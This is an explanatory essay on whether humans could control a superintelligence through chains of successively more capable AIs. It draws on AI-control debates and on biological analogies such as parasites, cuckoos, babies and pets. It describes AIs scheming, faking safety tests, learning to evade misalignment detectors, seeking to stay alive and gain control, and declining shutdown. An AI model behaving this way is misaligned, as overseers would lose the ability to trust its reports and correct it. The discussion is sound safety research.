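Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, argues in *Control Inversion* (2025) that meaningful control of a superintelligence is essentially unattainable. He says such control requires that people can understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He also argues that the first developer to build a superintelligence would not control it for long, if at all.

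Part of the argument is that control is adversarial, and that people would eventually lose to an opponent that is faster and better at strategy, whatever restrictions they started with. Jack Clark (2025), who works at the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 435* that such arguments are getting harder to rebut, since problems that Aguirre and others predicted years ago now appear in AI systems that people use. The predictions that have come true are good evidence that conflicts will happen, but weaker evidence about who would win.

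Defenders of chains would say that the person only has to face AI 1, not the superintelligence. Aguirre's argument about conflict therefore bears on premise 2 only if a slightly more capable system also beats its controller. Such a system often wouldn't win if its controller holds the off switch and can inspect its work. But AI 10 can choose to fight the person directly, so C's ways of getting around B matter again here.

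Aguirre's argument about speed is harder to answer with a chain. It applies even to a perfectly aligned superintelligence, which Aguirre compares to a company that runs fifty times as fast as its chief executive. Suppose each AI in a chain thinks twice as fast as its controller. Every gap is modest, but AI 10 thinks about a thousand times as fast as the person. While the person spends a minute on a question, AI 10 has the equivalent of seventeen hours, and while the person sleeps for a night, it has the equivalent of most of a year. Adding more links makes each gap smaller but doesn't speed up the person.

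Aguirre leaves open one theoretical path to controlled superintelligence, in which developers use formally verified systems, whose properties they have proved mathematically, and expand capability gradually and with extreme care. This would take a near-complete reversal of current priorities. The Future of Life Institute's *Congress Considers Banning State AI Laws... Again* (2025) likewise limits the conclusion to the current development path. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, is less pessimistic. In an interview summarised by Reed (2026), he says that AI companies' alignment plans might work, but that there is no compelling evidence they would still work once AI surpasses human level.

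The difference in speed is a problem even on the careful path. If AI 10 must wait for the person's approval, it loses nearly all the advantage of thinking quickly. AI 9 could approve most decisions instead and stop AI 10 almost at once, but then the person isn't making those decisions. The person can set rules in advance and review a few decisions afterwards, but otherwise they depend on AI 9 to stop what they would have stopped.

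## The view that the chain passes on trust, not control

If people rely on AI 9 to stop what they themselves would have stopped, they are trusting AI 9 rather than controlling AI 10. Some defenders of chains accept this and say trust is all a chain can offer. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, took this position in 2025, in an essay on handing safety work over to AI and in a long argument with Yudkowsky in the comments.

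Clymer expects human control to fade whether or not anyone decides to give it up. A researcher might have AI agents that finish 10,000 four-hour tasks every day, about twenty years of full-time work for one person. The researcher would still have to press "approve", but couldn't keep up and wouldn't know if the agents were faking safety results. Clymer therefore asks only whether handing over is safer than keeping people nominally in charge, since people also leak secrets, make mistakes and get used to ignoring alarms. The AIs should be more capable than the people they replace at everything the job requires, and more trustworthy, which for Clymer means that they will go on behaving as they did in tests. AIs could meet this standard and still be very dangerous if the people would have done badly too.

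### From controlling to creating

Clymer illustrated the idea with Yudkowsky as the expert. Developers train an AI to do what Yudkowsky could do in three months. That AI builds one that can do what Yudkowsky could do in six months, which builds one that can do a year's worth, and so on. Twelve doublings turn three months into about a thousand years. (Clymer's suggestion for how each AI could build the next, by combining many copies of itself, is a form of iterated amplification and meets the same objection about long thinking.)

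The steps are small so that each AI can test its successor on work much like what it will do next. If the successor behaves very differently after the handover, Clymer thinks the most likely explanation is that it was faking good behaviour during the tests, so each AI mostly has to check its successor for faking.

Yudkowsky compared this to people with an IQ of 60 controlling people with an IQ of 80, who control people with an IQ of 100, and so on up to 140, so that the people at the bottom are "genuinely in charge" of a government and getting honest reports from it. Clymer accepted the comparison but replaced "controlling" with "creating".

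In a comment reproduced in *All of Eliezer Yudkowsky's Comments + Replies*, Yudkowsky asked whether the plan therefore failed at its first step. Clymer conceded that people could not control AIs doing thousands of years of work, if control means leaving an AI no way to act unsafely. The three-month AI can control the six-month AI's work on short tasks, but has to trust it to build the twelve-month AI. Clymer claimed that trust, unlike control, survives each handover. People could trust the last AIs to do the work even though those AIs would be "fully capable of doing something else instead".

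Replacing "controlling" with "creating" helps, because a creator can influence what the agent wants and reject it before it has any power, whereas a controller has to cope with whatever it wants. If C doesn't want to deceive B, its ability to do so matters much less. But creators still have to find out what they have made. If people with an IQ of 60 were choosing among candidates with an IQ of 80, the candidates could often guess what their interviewers wanted to hear.

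Trust doesn't automatically pass through a chain either. A patient may trust a surgeon to operate without trusting the surgeon to choose the hospital's next director. For trust to reach AI 10, people must trust AI 1 to behave well, to judge whether AI 2 will behave well, and to judge whether AI 2 is a good judge of successors. An honest AI that trusts its successor too readily would still break the chain.

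A commenter gave another example of failure without faking, in which a kind, well-behaved musician is put in charge of difficult economic decisions and handles them badly. The musician's niceness was real, but it didn't include the skills for the new job. Clymer replied that developers would have to show separately that the AIs were as skilled as top human experts. That is reasonable, but it means each AI has to check much more than whether its successor is faking.

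### Learning from judges who can't judge

Yudkowsky's main question was how people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could train an AI to give them good ones. Yudkowsky's example was Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, which in 2020 had published forecasts that put human-level AI around 2050. Imagine that it holds an essay contest to find out what it is getting wrong, and that its judges always give the prize to someone who says there is even less to worry about than they thought. An AI that learns from these judges will learn to reassure them. Machine learning can often turn the ability to check a solution into the ability to find one, but if the checkers have blind spots, training will find those too. (Other commenters thought this was unfair to Open Philanthropy, whose forecast gave a 15 per cent chance of such AI before 2036, but the question doesn't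 depend on the example.)

In *Training AI to do alignment research* (2025), Clymer answered that people should grade how an AI reasons rather than what it concludes. Graders would check whether it changes its mind by the right amount when it sees new evidence and whether it notices what it doesn't know. They should use questions on which they have no strong opinions, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment, and avoid ones like whether to legalise guns. Developers would train several AIs in slightly different ways and let them debate important questions for the equivalent of many months. Clymer compares the graders to the sweepers in curling, who brush the ice to guide a sliding stone but don't place it on the target.

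This helps with some biases, but probably not with the one in Yudkowsky's example. Judges who always prefer reassuring essays are likely to think that playing down alarming evidence is good reasoning. Clymer's second suggestion, which is more convincing, is that developers keep everything published after 2020 out of the training data and see whether the AI makes the discoveries that people went on to make. The judges' biases would matter much less, because later research supplies most of the answers. But nobody has such answers for aligning a superintelligence. Chen, Wen and Kirchner found in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026) that AIs had already helped to reduce some alignment failures, but only ones that public benchmarks could measure.

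Clymer admits that the method doesn't work if the AIs are already seriously misaligned, and assumes that AIs which aren't will "mostly perform their work earnestly". A commenter thought this left out most of the possibilities, since an AI might not know what it wants, or might want different things in different surroundings. People are like this too, and the commenter expected that most groups of people told to solve alignment would eventually decide to do something else. Clymer was more hopeful, because societies full of people with mixed motives have often improved over time, for example by setting up agencies to deal with corrupt companies. But AIs could drift in ways that nobody has seen before, whereas the ways humans change their minds are fairly familiar.

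### What to do after catching a schemer

Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could train an AI to simulate him without the AI becoming dangerous, because a mind that capable would start to reflect on itself. Clymer wouldn't be surprised if this happened by default, and thought the main job of human safety researchers was to prevent it. Most of that job is dealing with scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate.

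Clymer hoped that developers could detect an AI's plan to defect in its reasoning. Another commenter asked what developers would do after detecting one, and said that every plan of this kind seemed to fail at that point. The commenter thought developers would have to stop, since retraining the AI would probably just teach it to hide such thoughts. Clymer suggested using one detector to check whether training against another had removed the scheming. The commenter replied that developers mostly wouldn't know whether they had made progress or had only trained away their warning signal.

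They could also scrap the AI, as Armstrong proposes doing with a faulty chain, and train a new one by a different method, using the detector only to decide which AI to keep. Matt MacDermott's *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025) compares this with training against the detector. Suppose one training method in ten produces an aligned AI, and developers have a test that 90 per cent of aligned AIs pass and 90 per cent of misaligned AIs fail. If they train 100 AIs by different methods, nine of the ten aligned AIs will pass, and so will nine of the 90 misaligned ones. An AI that passes therefore has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned.

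Now suppose they reward each AI during training for passing the test. If a misaligned AI needs only a tiny change to pass, training will probably do that without changing its goals. Nearly every AI will pass, but still only one in ten will be aligned. MacDermott compares this to two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. One stops strangers and asks them to translate a sentence, and soon finds a French speaker. The other puts up a poster offering the money to anyone who can say that sentence in French, and pays the first passer-by who looks it up.

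A 50 per cent chance is far too low for the first AI in a succession. A second test as good as the first would raise it to 90 per cent, but only if the two tests' errors are independent. Selection is also expensive, because only 18 of the 100 AIs pass the first test and developers would have to train five or six for each one they kept. MacDermott calculates that selection gives a 2 per cent chance of an aligned AI if only one method in a hundred works and aligned AIs are just twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones.

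Training methods may also succeed or fail together. If alignment is very hard, perhaps none of them will work, and developers who keep trying will eventually get a misaligned AI that passes the test for misalignment. If the test catches 90 per cent of misaligned AIs, this would take about ten attempts on average. A long run of failures should worry the developers before then, but that helps only if they are willing to stop.

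*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, points out that developers can't keep training and testing fully separate, because ordinary training already rewards many things that correlate with alignment. It recommends training on some signs of alignment and reserving others for testing. That is probably the best use of detectors, but in a succession people would apply it themselves only once. After that, each AI would have to be willing to scrap a promising successor that failed a test, even if a rival was about to catch up.

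### AIs that correct their successors

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), by Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny, makes the case for trust in much more detail. They use "deferring" to mean letting AIs do virtually all the work of building aligned successors, deal with outside dangers such as a reckless rival, and make the strategic decisions. They would much rather have more time for safety work, but think deferring is probably the best option without it. They mostly assume developers have already dealt with scheming, and discuss what else the AIs would need.

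Their main hope is what they call the "Basin of Good Deference". AIs in this basin are aligned, wise and competent enough to make their successors more so, so the first AI doesn't have to be perfect. Clymer had used a similar image, a ball that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl after a small push, to explain why errors might not build up over many handovers.

Whether the process corrects itself could depend on how many flaws the first AI has. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each step up in capability adds two flaws, and that each AI then removes half of its successor's flaws. If the first AI has ten flaws, its successors have six, then four, then three, and the number settles at about two. But if AIs with more than twenty flaws are too confused to remove any, a first AI with 25 will have successors with 27, 29 and 31.

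For the process to go well, Greenblatt and Stastny want several things to be true:

- The AIs let some group of people correct them or shut them down, and don't try to seize power.
- They do good work on confusing problems where people can't check the results, such as whether it is safe to build the next AI.
- They stay aligned through the equivalent of decades of work by thousands of copies or more.
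- They make AI safer as fast as they make it more capable, and still deal with outside dangers in time.

Clymer would add that the AIs need to make different mistakes, as in amplification, because otherwise a single persuasive piece of philosophy could spread through all of them.

Greenblatt and Stastny estimate that, given a good start, the AIs would have perhaps a more than 90 per cent chance of managing the risks successfully, even with a lead over rivals of only about a month. They are fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but say it is unclear how it works or how hard it would be to get into. Their estimate leaves out much of the danger because it assumes a good start, which may be the hard part.

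They would hand over to AIs only slightly more capable than the job requires, because weaker AIs are less likely to scheme and easier to check. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of a related plan, sets the minimum at AI that can automate AI research and ongoing technical safety work. Greenblatt and Stastny suggest aiming for judgement as good as that of top human safety researchers. They think the judgement of any of several well-known researchers would be good enough, even though those researchers disagree with one another a great deal.

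Testing for this is difficult. Developers could give the AIs a trial project lasting a fifth as long as the real one, but in some fields people might need years to check the results. Developers also can't test the AIs on the most dangerous tasks, such as building a smarter AI, without having them do those tasks. An author of *AI 2040 Plan A*, a 2026 scenario, thinks people should mostly be handing over to AIs by the time of its epilogue. But he or she concedes that making the AIs philosophically competent enough may be very difficult, and that they may not become so by default.

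The basin itself also has a problem, because an AI can only correct flaws it recognises as flaws. If its goals are slightly wrong, it may carefully pass them on. One critic described two kinds of AI that a search for schemers might miss. The first has goals that agree with people's until it gets powerful enough to pursue them to extremes. The second has goals that conflict with people's but hasn't thought clearly enough to notice, so making it wiser would make it dangerous. This is why it matters so much that the AIs accept correction from people, who might object to something the AIs approve of. But people would have to spot the problem in work they had handed over partly because they couldn't follow it.

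### Handing over trust and handing over decisions

People who rely on AI can hand off two different things, trust and decisions. Some writers say people hand off trust when they give up the power to check an AI, so that it could ruin them and they couldn't prevent it. For example, a programmer might let an AI write code without being able to spot a hidden security hole. People hand off decisions when the AI makes the choices in practice, even if a person still signs them off, as when a programmer accepts whatever design the AI suggests.

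In the example of AI 10 rebuilding a country's electricity grid, the possibilities look like this:

| What people hand over | What they keep | What they lose |
|---|---|---|
| The power to check | They choose which regions get power first, and AI 10 does as they say | They couldn't take the grid back if AI 10 stopped obeying |
| Decisions | They can spot serious harm, cut AI 10 off and run the grid by hand | They no longer choose the plans, unless they step in |
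| Both | They have whatever say AI 10 allows them | They can neither make the choices nor enforce them |

An AI could be completely honest and obedient but have different values or a greater taste for risk, and people might then sensibly want its help but keep the decisions for themselves. They can also give up decisions without meaning to. In one scenario, a superintelligent AI negotiates a treaty with its Chinese counterpart, and the human committee in charge raises no objections. Whenever committee members objected in the past, the AI patiently explained why they were wrong, and they ended up agreeing.

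There are reasons to deliberately give up the power to check AIs. For example, two rival states might let AIs enforce a treaty that neither would trust the other's leaders to keep. But some forecasters expect developers to give up that power too early and to hand over decisions too late. For a while, AIs would be able to take over the world but wouldn't be allowed to fix problems that they could solve better than people.

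Others find "handing off trust" too vague. A company's employees could destroy it if they all acted together, yet few would say that its shareholders have handed off trust. They would rather ask how much oversight remains and how many different AIs compete with one another. These questions are a better way to compare chains, since humans give up less with a chain of ten varied AIs that check one another than with a chain of ten copies of the same AI.

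Greenblatt and Stastny would hand AIs both decisions and the power to check, at least for the work of managing AI risk. They want people to keep deciding long-run questions of value, such as how to govern the Earth, and they want the AIs to accept being shut down. But they define full deference as a situation in which people would be in trouble if the AIs were badly misaligned. People could therefore decide those questions and shut the AIs down only as long as the AIs chose to let them.

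Some supporters of deferring to AIs would do so even if there were a serious chance that the AIs were scheming, because the alternatives might be worse. They may be right, but they would be gambling rather than trusting the AIs, since they would have no good reason to expect the AIs to behave well.

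## Parasites, infants and pets: cases where the less capable steer the more capable

If people had influence over a superintelligence only as long as it allowed them to, they would be in much the same position as a baby, whose mother could ignore it but almost never does. Babies, cuckoo chicks, house cats and at least one single-celled parasite all get something they need from a far more capable animal. Whether people could do the same with a superintelligence depends on how the influence in these cases arose, how much of the more capable animal's behaviour it covers, and what happens when the two want different things.

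### A parasite that makes rats less afraid of cats

*Toxoplasma gondii* can infect any warm-blooded animal but reproduces sexually only in cats. It forms cysts in a rat's brain and muscles, and reaches a cat when the cat eats the rat. A strain of the parasite that made rats easier for cats to catch would therefore tend to leave more offspring.

Berdoy, Webster and Macdonald, in *Fatal attraction in rats infected with Toxoplasma gondii* (2000), tested whether infection has this effect. Each rat spent its nights in an open-topped pen. One corner smelled of the rat's own bedding, one of cat urine and one of rabbit urine, and the fourth held only fresh woodchips and water. The team moved the smells around between tests and scored 670 hours of video without knowing which rats had the parasite. Uninfected rats avoided the cat corner, but infected rats did not, and some were attracted to it.

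The change seems to be selective in rats. Webster (2025) recounts in *Who makes the decisions?* that infection didn't change how they reacted to the smell of rabbits, dogs, mink or foxes. Infected rats also kept their rank in the colony and mated as often as the others, so they weren't simply ill. They were more active and less wary of new things, which would also make them easier to catch.

Other rat experiments have found the same attraction, including *Toxoplasma gondii induced cognitive impairment in rats via dysregulation of dopamine receptors* (2023), which used three strains of the parasite but only six rats per group. There is also some evidence about the mechanism. *Predator Cat Odors Activate Sexual Arousal Pathways* (House, Vyas and Sapolsky, 2011) found that the smell of cats produces unusual activity in infected rats' brains, in areas that normally drive defensive behaviour and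 in pathways involved in sexual arousal. In *The role of parasite-produced dopamine in Toxoplasma gondii-altered host behaviour* (2025), Calvo-Urbano, Kaushik and colleagues engineered parasites to make more of an enzyme used to produce dopamine, a chemical signal involved in motivation. The more of the enzyme the engineered parasites made, the more time rats spent near the cat smell. But ordinary parasites had a stronger effect than any of the engineered ones, and two earlier studies in mice had found no link with the enzyme.

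Evidence from mice also casts doubt on the idea that the parasite targets the fear of cats. *Neuroinflammation-Associated Aspecific Manipulation of Mouse Predator Fear by Toxoplasma gondii* (Boillat, Hammoudi and colleagues, 2020) found that infected mice were less anxious in general. They explored fox odour, approached an anaesthetised rat (which mice normally fear) and touched the experimenter's hand. Mice with more brain cysts changed more, and Boillat and colleagues attribute this to inflammation. *Behavioral biology of Toxoplasma gondii infection* (Tong, Pavey and colleagues, 2021) suggests that both sides may be right, because mild strains in rats tend to have specific effects, while virulent strains in inbred mice cause sickness and much broader effects.

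Tong and colleagues also point out that nobody knows whether cats are more likely to eat infected rodents than uninfected ones. In one field study, *High prevalence rates of Toxoplasma gondii in cat-hunted small mammals* (2023), 11 per cent of the water voles caught by cats were infected, while none of those caught in traps were. This is consistent with the parasite helping cats catch voles, but the trapped voles came from other places and times, which may explain the difference instead.

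Even if the strongest claims about the parasite are true, it can steer its host in only one way. It can't get a rat to fetch food or avoid a trap, and it can't turn the effect off when the effect is useless. The parasite can't reproduce sexually in a shark, yet Webster mentions that sea otters with moderate to severe brain inflammation from the parasite were 3.7 times as likely to be attacked by sharks.

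The boldest claim about *Toxoplasma* in the wild is that it makes wolves take more risks. Meyer, Cassidy and colleagues (2022) make this claim in *Parasitic infection increases risk-taking in a social, intermediate host carnivore*, using 26 years of records from Yellowstone National Park, where wolves probably pick up the parasite from cougars. Compared with uninfected wolves, infected wolves had nearly 12 times the odds of leaving their pack and 46 times the odds of becoming a pack leader. The second figure is extremely imprecise, since its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from no effect to about 2,000 times the odds.

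The comparison is also weak because Meyer and colleagues counted what infected wolves did after their blood tests, but what uninfected wolves did before theirs. This compares later life with earlier life, and young wolves rarely lead packs. At the time of the blood tests, 24 per cent of leaders and 30 per cent of other wolves were infected, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A recent review, *Toxoplasma gondii in Wild Cervids and Wild Canids* (2026), likewise warns that age, habitat or contact with cougars could account for the association.

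### Cuckoo chicks and their foster parents

A common cuckoo lays its egg in another bird's nest, and the chick pushes out the other eggs and nestlings. The foster parents, often small reed warblers, feed the chick long after it has outgrown them. Times Higher Education reported that when Nick Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble of the University of Cambridge replaced a brood with a single blackbird chick, the parents brought it one chick's share of food, so size alone doesn't explain the feeding. When the researchers also played a cuckoo chick's rapid call, which sounds like a nest full of hungry warblers, the parents brought enough for a whole brood.

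Natural selection limits how much ordinary chicks exaggerate their hunger, because extra food for one chick leaves less for the siblings who share its genes. A cuckoo chick has no relatives in the nest, so natural selection has not limited its begging in the same way.

The call doesn't work on every bird. In *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* (2025), Tian, Han and colleagues played cuckoo calls at the nests of barn swallows, a species cuckoos rarely parasitize. They expected the swallows to bring more food, but fathers made fewer feeding trips than when the speaker was silent. Mothers also made fewer trips when they heard cuckoos that warblers had raised. Tian and colleagues conclude that a call adapted to one host may be a handicap with another.

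Some parasitic birds are more flexible. According to *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds*, Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo chicks normally sound like the fairy-wrens that raise them, but if moved to a thornbill's nest, they gradually change their calls to match young thornbills. After leaving the nest, great spotted cuckoos can get food from magpies that didn't raise them. These magpies provided 43 per cent of the feedings observed in *Great Spotted Cuckoo Fledglings Often Receive Feedings from Other Magpie Adults*.

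Cuckoos are a better example than babies of the less capable side winning a conflict, because a warbler that raises a cuckoo loses its own brood. But a cuckoo can only get a warbler to do what warblers already do for their own chicks. The host species can also evolve defences. Langmore, Grealy and colleagues report in *Coevolution with hosts underpins speciation* (2024) that the hosts of bronze-cuckoos reject cuckoo nestlings, so the cuckoos that survive tend to look like the host's own young. Both sides evolve over many generations, at roughly similar speeds. A superintelligence that noticed people were exploiting one of its habits might change that habit within hours.

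### Babies, mothers and Hinton's proposal

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, proposed at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that people try to be to AI what babies are to their mothers, as Rogelberg (2025) reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*. Hinton expects any smart AI to develop two subgoals, staying alive and gaining more control. He argued that trying to keep such machines permanently subservient won't work, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. He thinks developers should instead give them something like a maternal instinct. Fortune (2025) reported that a baby controlling its mother was the only example he could cite of a less intelligent being having sway over a more intelligent one.

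In remarks quoted in Futurism's *Mommy Issues*, Hinton also predicted that most of these AI mothers would not want to get rid of the instinct, "because they don't want us to die". This is a good argument about changes that the AI chooses knowingly. A mother who loves her child would refuse a pill that made her stop, because she can foresee what would happen to the child. But the AI's concern for people could still weaken by accident, or it could build a successor that cares less than it intended.

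A baby has only limited control over its mother. Its crying can get her out of bed at three in the morning, but this works because she already cares about the baby, and it stops working when she thinks she knows better. She will hold a screaming baby still for a vaccination because she loves it. Mothers also decide when to stop breastfeeding and where the family lives. A superintelligence that cared about people in this way might treat them well and constantly overrule them, like Yampolskiy's example of a car that takes its passenger to the gym.

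Evolution made mothers respond to their infants, because infants that nobody fed died and left no descendants. AI has no such history, so developers would have to create the care on purpose. In *We're Toast*, a sceptical column about Hinton's more recent remarks, Duke (2026) asks how anyone would make AI "really care about us", and whether treating a self-aware machine justly and nicely would secure its goodwill. Hinton's comparison describes the result he wants but gives no method for producing it.

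The AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, who spoke at the same conference, thought Hinton had framed the problem wrongly and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, described Hinton's proposal as a simpler version of his own, in which AI systems can act only to achieve objectives that people give them, within built-in guardrails. The two proposals are quite different, because LeCun's AI would be under human command, whereas a mother looks after her baby because of objectives of her own.

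Hinton still supports barriers in the meantime. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October Hinton joined about 400 scientists in asking for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack. He also warned that if AI takes over, people won't get a second chance. Maternal AI has the same problem, because developers who found they had got the instinct slightly wrong might no longer be able to correct it.

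### Cats, dogs and their owners

Pets also steer more capable humans. Cats and dogs get food, warmth and medical treatment from people who could give them nothing, and some of their methods resemble a baby's. Karen McComb and colleagues found in 2009 that cats asking for food can add a high-pitched, cry-like sound to their purr, and that people find these purrs more urgent and less pleasant than ordinary ones, even if they have never owned a cat. Dogs have a well-developed muscle, mostly absent in wolves, that raises the inner eyebrow and gives them a sad, childlike look that many owners find hard to resist.

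Dogs probably gained this look partly because people preferred dogs that had it, perhaps without meaning to. This matters for the comparison with AI because humans, the more capable species, did much of the selecting by deciding which dogs would breed, and they also selected for obedience. Few people would want a superintelligence to breed humans to be appealing in the same way.

Owners also keep the important decisions. A cat may be able to get a better brand of food by refusing the one it's given, but its owner decides where it lives, whether to have it neutered, whether to bring home a dog, and when a vet should end its life.

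### How a small part of the brain steers the rest

Byrnes, the critic of Belrose and Pope, describes a case in the human brain, which he divides into a part that learns and a part that steers. The learning part includes the cortex, makes up about 96 per cent of the brain's volume, and starts life knowing almost nothing. The steering part consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and contains inborn machinery for hunger, pain, fear and social drives. Byrnes thinks this division of labour is real, though he rejects the popular account that the steering structures are an ancient brain with a newer one on top.

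The steering part can't understand a plan to become a doctor. In Byrnes's account, it doesn't need to:

1. The cortex produces a thought, such as the idea of walking to the kitchen.
2. Other circuits, which have learned from experience, predict what the thought will lead to in terms the steering part can use, such as food or pain.
3. The steering part combines these predictions with what it knows about the state of the body, and sends back a signal that makes the thought more or less appealing.
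4. The cortex keeps the thought or moves on to another, and over the years the signals shape what the person wants.

An experiment by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge, which Byrnes has discussed, shows how quickly the body's state can change what an animal wants. Rats learned to avoid a lever that appeared whenever they were about to get a squirt of unpleasantly strong salt water in the mouth. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats short of salt. The next time the lever appeared, the rats approached and nibbled it, although they had never been short of salt before and had never enjoyed what came with the lever.

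This influence is much wider than a cuckoo's, because hunger, pain and the wish for other people's approval affect nearly everything a person does. But it controls people only loosely. They diet, go on hunger strike and use contraception, and some take drugs that produce the feeling of reward without any of the things that reward evolved to encourage. Byrnes thinks developers might one day build AI with a similar steering part, but he thinks it is still unknown which signals would give it good motives. The cortex also can't move out of the skull or easily rewire the hypothalamus, whereas an AI might be able to do the equivalent.

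### Is any of these a chain?

Each case so far has involved one link, but a shepherd who moves sheep with a dog uses a chain. The shepherd whistles, the dog turns, and the flock goes through the gate. However, the shepherd is more capable than the dog, and the dog is more capable than the sheep at everything that matters for herding. The chain extends the shepherd's control to animals that are faster than the shepherd but already easy to outwit.

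In the chain from *Toxoplasma* to rat to cat, the parasite is far less capable than either animal, and the cat is at least as capable as the rat. But the parasite doesn't control the cat through the rat. The cat was already hunting, and the rat only gets caught. If the cat isn't hungry, neither the rat nor the parasite can make it eat.

The wolves come closer to a chain of controllers. Meyer and colleagues suggest that an infected leader might seek out the scent of cougars and take the whole pack with it, or that the others might copy the leader's taste for risk. The parasite would then influence the pack through its leader. But nobody has confirmed this hypothesis, and the other wolves are no more capable than their leader.

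Babies can sometimes influence people more capable than their parents. When a baby with an ear infection cries, its mother takes it to a doctor, who knows far more about ears than either of them and treats the infection. The baby gets what it needs through an intermediary. But it didn't ask for a doctor and may fight the treatment, so the mother and doctor are caring for it rather than following its instructions.

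Genes, one of Ashby's examples, are perhaps the best candidate for such a chain. They build the steering part of the brain, which then steers the cortex. Each of these two steps goes up in capability, but genes can't provide new instructions when the cortex works against them, as it does with contraception.

Researchers studying these cases have not documented a less capable organism controlling a more capable one through a chain of intermediate controllers. This is only weak evidence that such chains are impossible, because biologists who study parasites or pets have had little reason to look for them. But people who want to build such a chain have no known natural example to copy.

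The single links fall into three groups, apart from the brain:

| Kind of influence | Cases | What it covers | What happens in a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow manipulation | *Toxoplasma* and rats; cuckoo chicks and foster parents | A few behaviours | The less capable side can win, until the other evolves a defence |
| Evolved care | Babies and mothers; pets and owners | Much of what the less capable side needs | The more capable side usually decides |
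| Command | Shepherds and dogs | Anything the dog can learn to do on cue | The shepherd usually wins, but is also the more capable side |

Only command meets the definition of control, and in the one clear case of it, the more capable party commands the less capable one. A shepherd can call off a dog in the middle of a chase, but a cuckoo can't give a warbler a new task, and a baby can't overrule its mother. Babies are still better placed than cuckoos because they have something close to trust, and a mother who notices that her baby is disrupting her sleep goes on feeding it. The brain is harder to classify because the hypothalamus usually gets a person to eat whatever the cortex has planned, but it can't make a determined hunger striker eat.

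## What comparisons between species show about superintelligence

People who doubt that humans could control a superintelligence usually compare us with apes. A chimpanzee is stronger than a person, yet people decide how much forest chimpanzees have left. Yudkowsky used this comparison in 2017 against the AI researcher François Chollet, who had argued that AI would not rapidly improve itself into superintelligence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the same worry the gorilla problem, and asks whether people can stay in charge of their own future alongside machines more intelligent than they are. Campanella (2024) describes how, about ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas gave rise by accident to the human line, which was physically weaker but cleverer and went on to dominate the world. Campanella warns that people now risk creating something that will outsmart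 them in turn, "not by accident, but by design".

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) opens with a fable about sparrows who are tired of building their own nests and decide to find an owl's egg and raise the chick as a helper. One sparrow, Scronkfinkle, asks whether they should first work out how to tame an owl. The others reply that finding an egg will be hard enough, and leave to look for one. The few who stay behind discover that it is very difficult to learn how to tame owls without one to practise on, and Bostrom leaves the story unfinished. The sparrows are in a better position than the gorillas, because they choose to bring the owl in and can rear it from the egg. A defender of chains would advise them to start with a bird whose abilities lie between theirs and the owl's, such as a starling.

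A more general claim is that a less intelligent species has never controlled a more intelligent one, at least not for long. Hinton has made a similar point about the lack of examples. In *Does AI pose an existential risk by default?*, Bowkis (2025) offers countries and large companies as counterexamples, since people control them to some extent even though they can do far more than any individual. But these organisations are made of people, so we can't learn much about species from them.

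### What apes never got to do

AI developers have far more power over their systems than any ape ever had over humans. They choose what to train a model on and which behaviour to reward. They can question it, put identical copies through the same situation a thousand times, and restore an earlier version. Gorillas might still be in charge if they had been able to choose which early humans had children, watch how each one used a spear in hundreds of staged encounters, and undo any generation that attacked a gorilla.

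Some critics think this gives developers too much credit. Programmers write ordinary software line by line and can usually say what each line is for, but nobody writes a neural network that way. Training searches through an enormous number of possible networks until it finds one that scores well, so developers get a system that works but don't know how it works. This is more like breeding than engineering. Developers are still in a much better position than the apes were, but like breeders, they can get results they didn't expect.

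Other differences make things worse for people than they were for apes. A commenter in the forum discussion *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* pointed out that it takes 20 to 30 years to train a human expert, whereas an AI might copy itself within minutes. One AI could also be an expert in every field, so a discovery in one field wouldn't take decades to reach another. Another commenter imagined being awake for one day a month while everyone else carried on as normal, and expected to be completely overwhelmed after a few of these days.

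Humans also took millions of years to become much more capable than the other apes, but AI might become much more capable than humans in a few years. If AI went from human level to AI 10 in five years, the people building the chain would have six months on average to build, test and approve each system. If a fault took a year to show up, they would have added about two more systems by the time anyone noticed it.

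People and chimpanzees share some feelings inherited from common ancestors. *Are We Their Chimps?*, a forum post, predicts that a similar connection will protect us from superintelligence. It argues that a capable enough AI that learns enough about the world will see people as its forerunners and identify with them, much as people identify somewhat with chimpanzees. The post also expects the AI to want to preserve itself, and therefore to want to preserve people. When a commenter remarked that chimps don't have many rights, the author cited Jane Goodall, who spent decades studying chimpanzees and campaigning for them.

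The replies were fairly convincing. Goodall wasn't typical of clever people, and top mathematicians don't consistently become conservationists. Most people would happily trade the well-being of chimpanzees for other things they care about more, so a superintelligence that treated us as we treat chimpanzees would be bad for us. It may not treat us even that well, because there is little reason to expect its psychology to be like ours. Learning about human sympathy from what people have written doesn't guarantee that an AI will feel any. And Goodall cared for chimpanzees without taking orders from them, so even a superintelligence that cared for us in the same way wouldn't be under our control.

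### Looking inside the machine

People can look inside an AI, as Belrose and Pope stress, whereas no ape could look inside a human head to see what the human was planning. People are slowly learning to understand what they find inside AIs.

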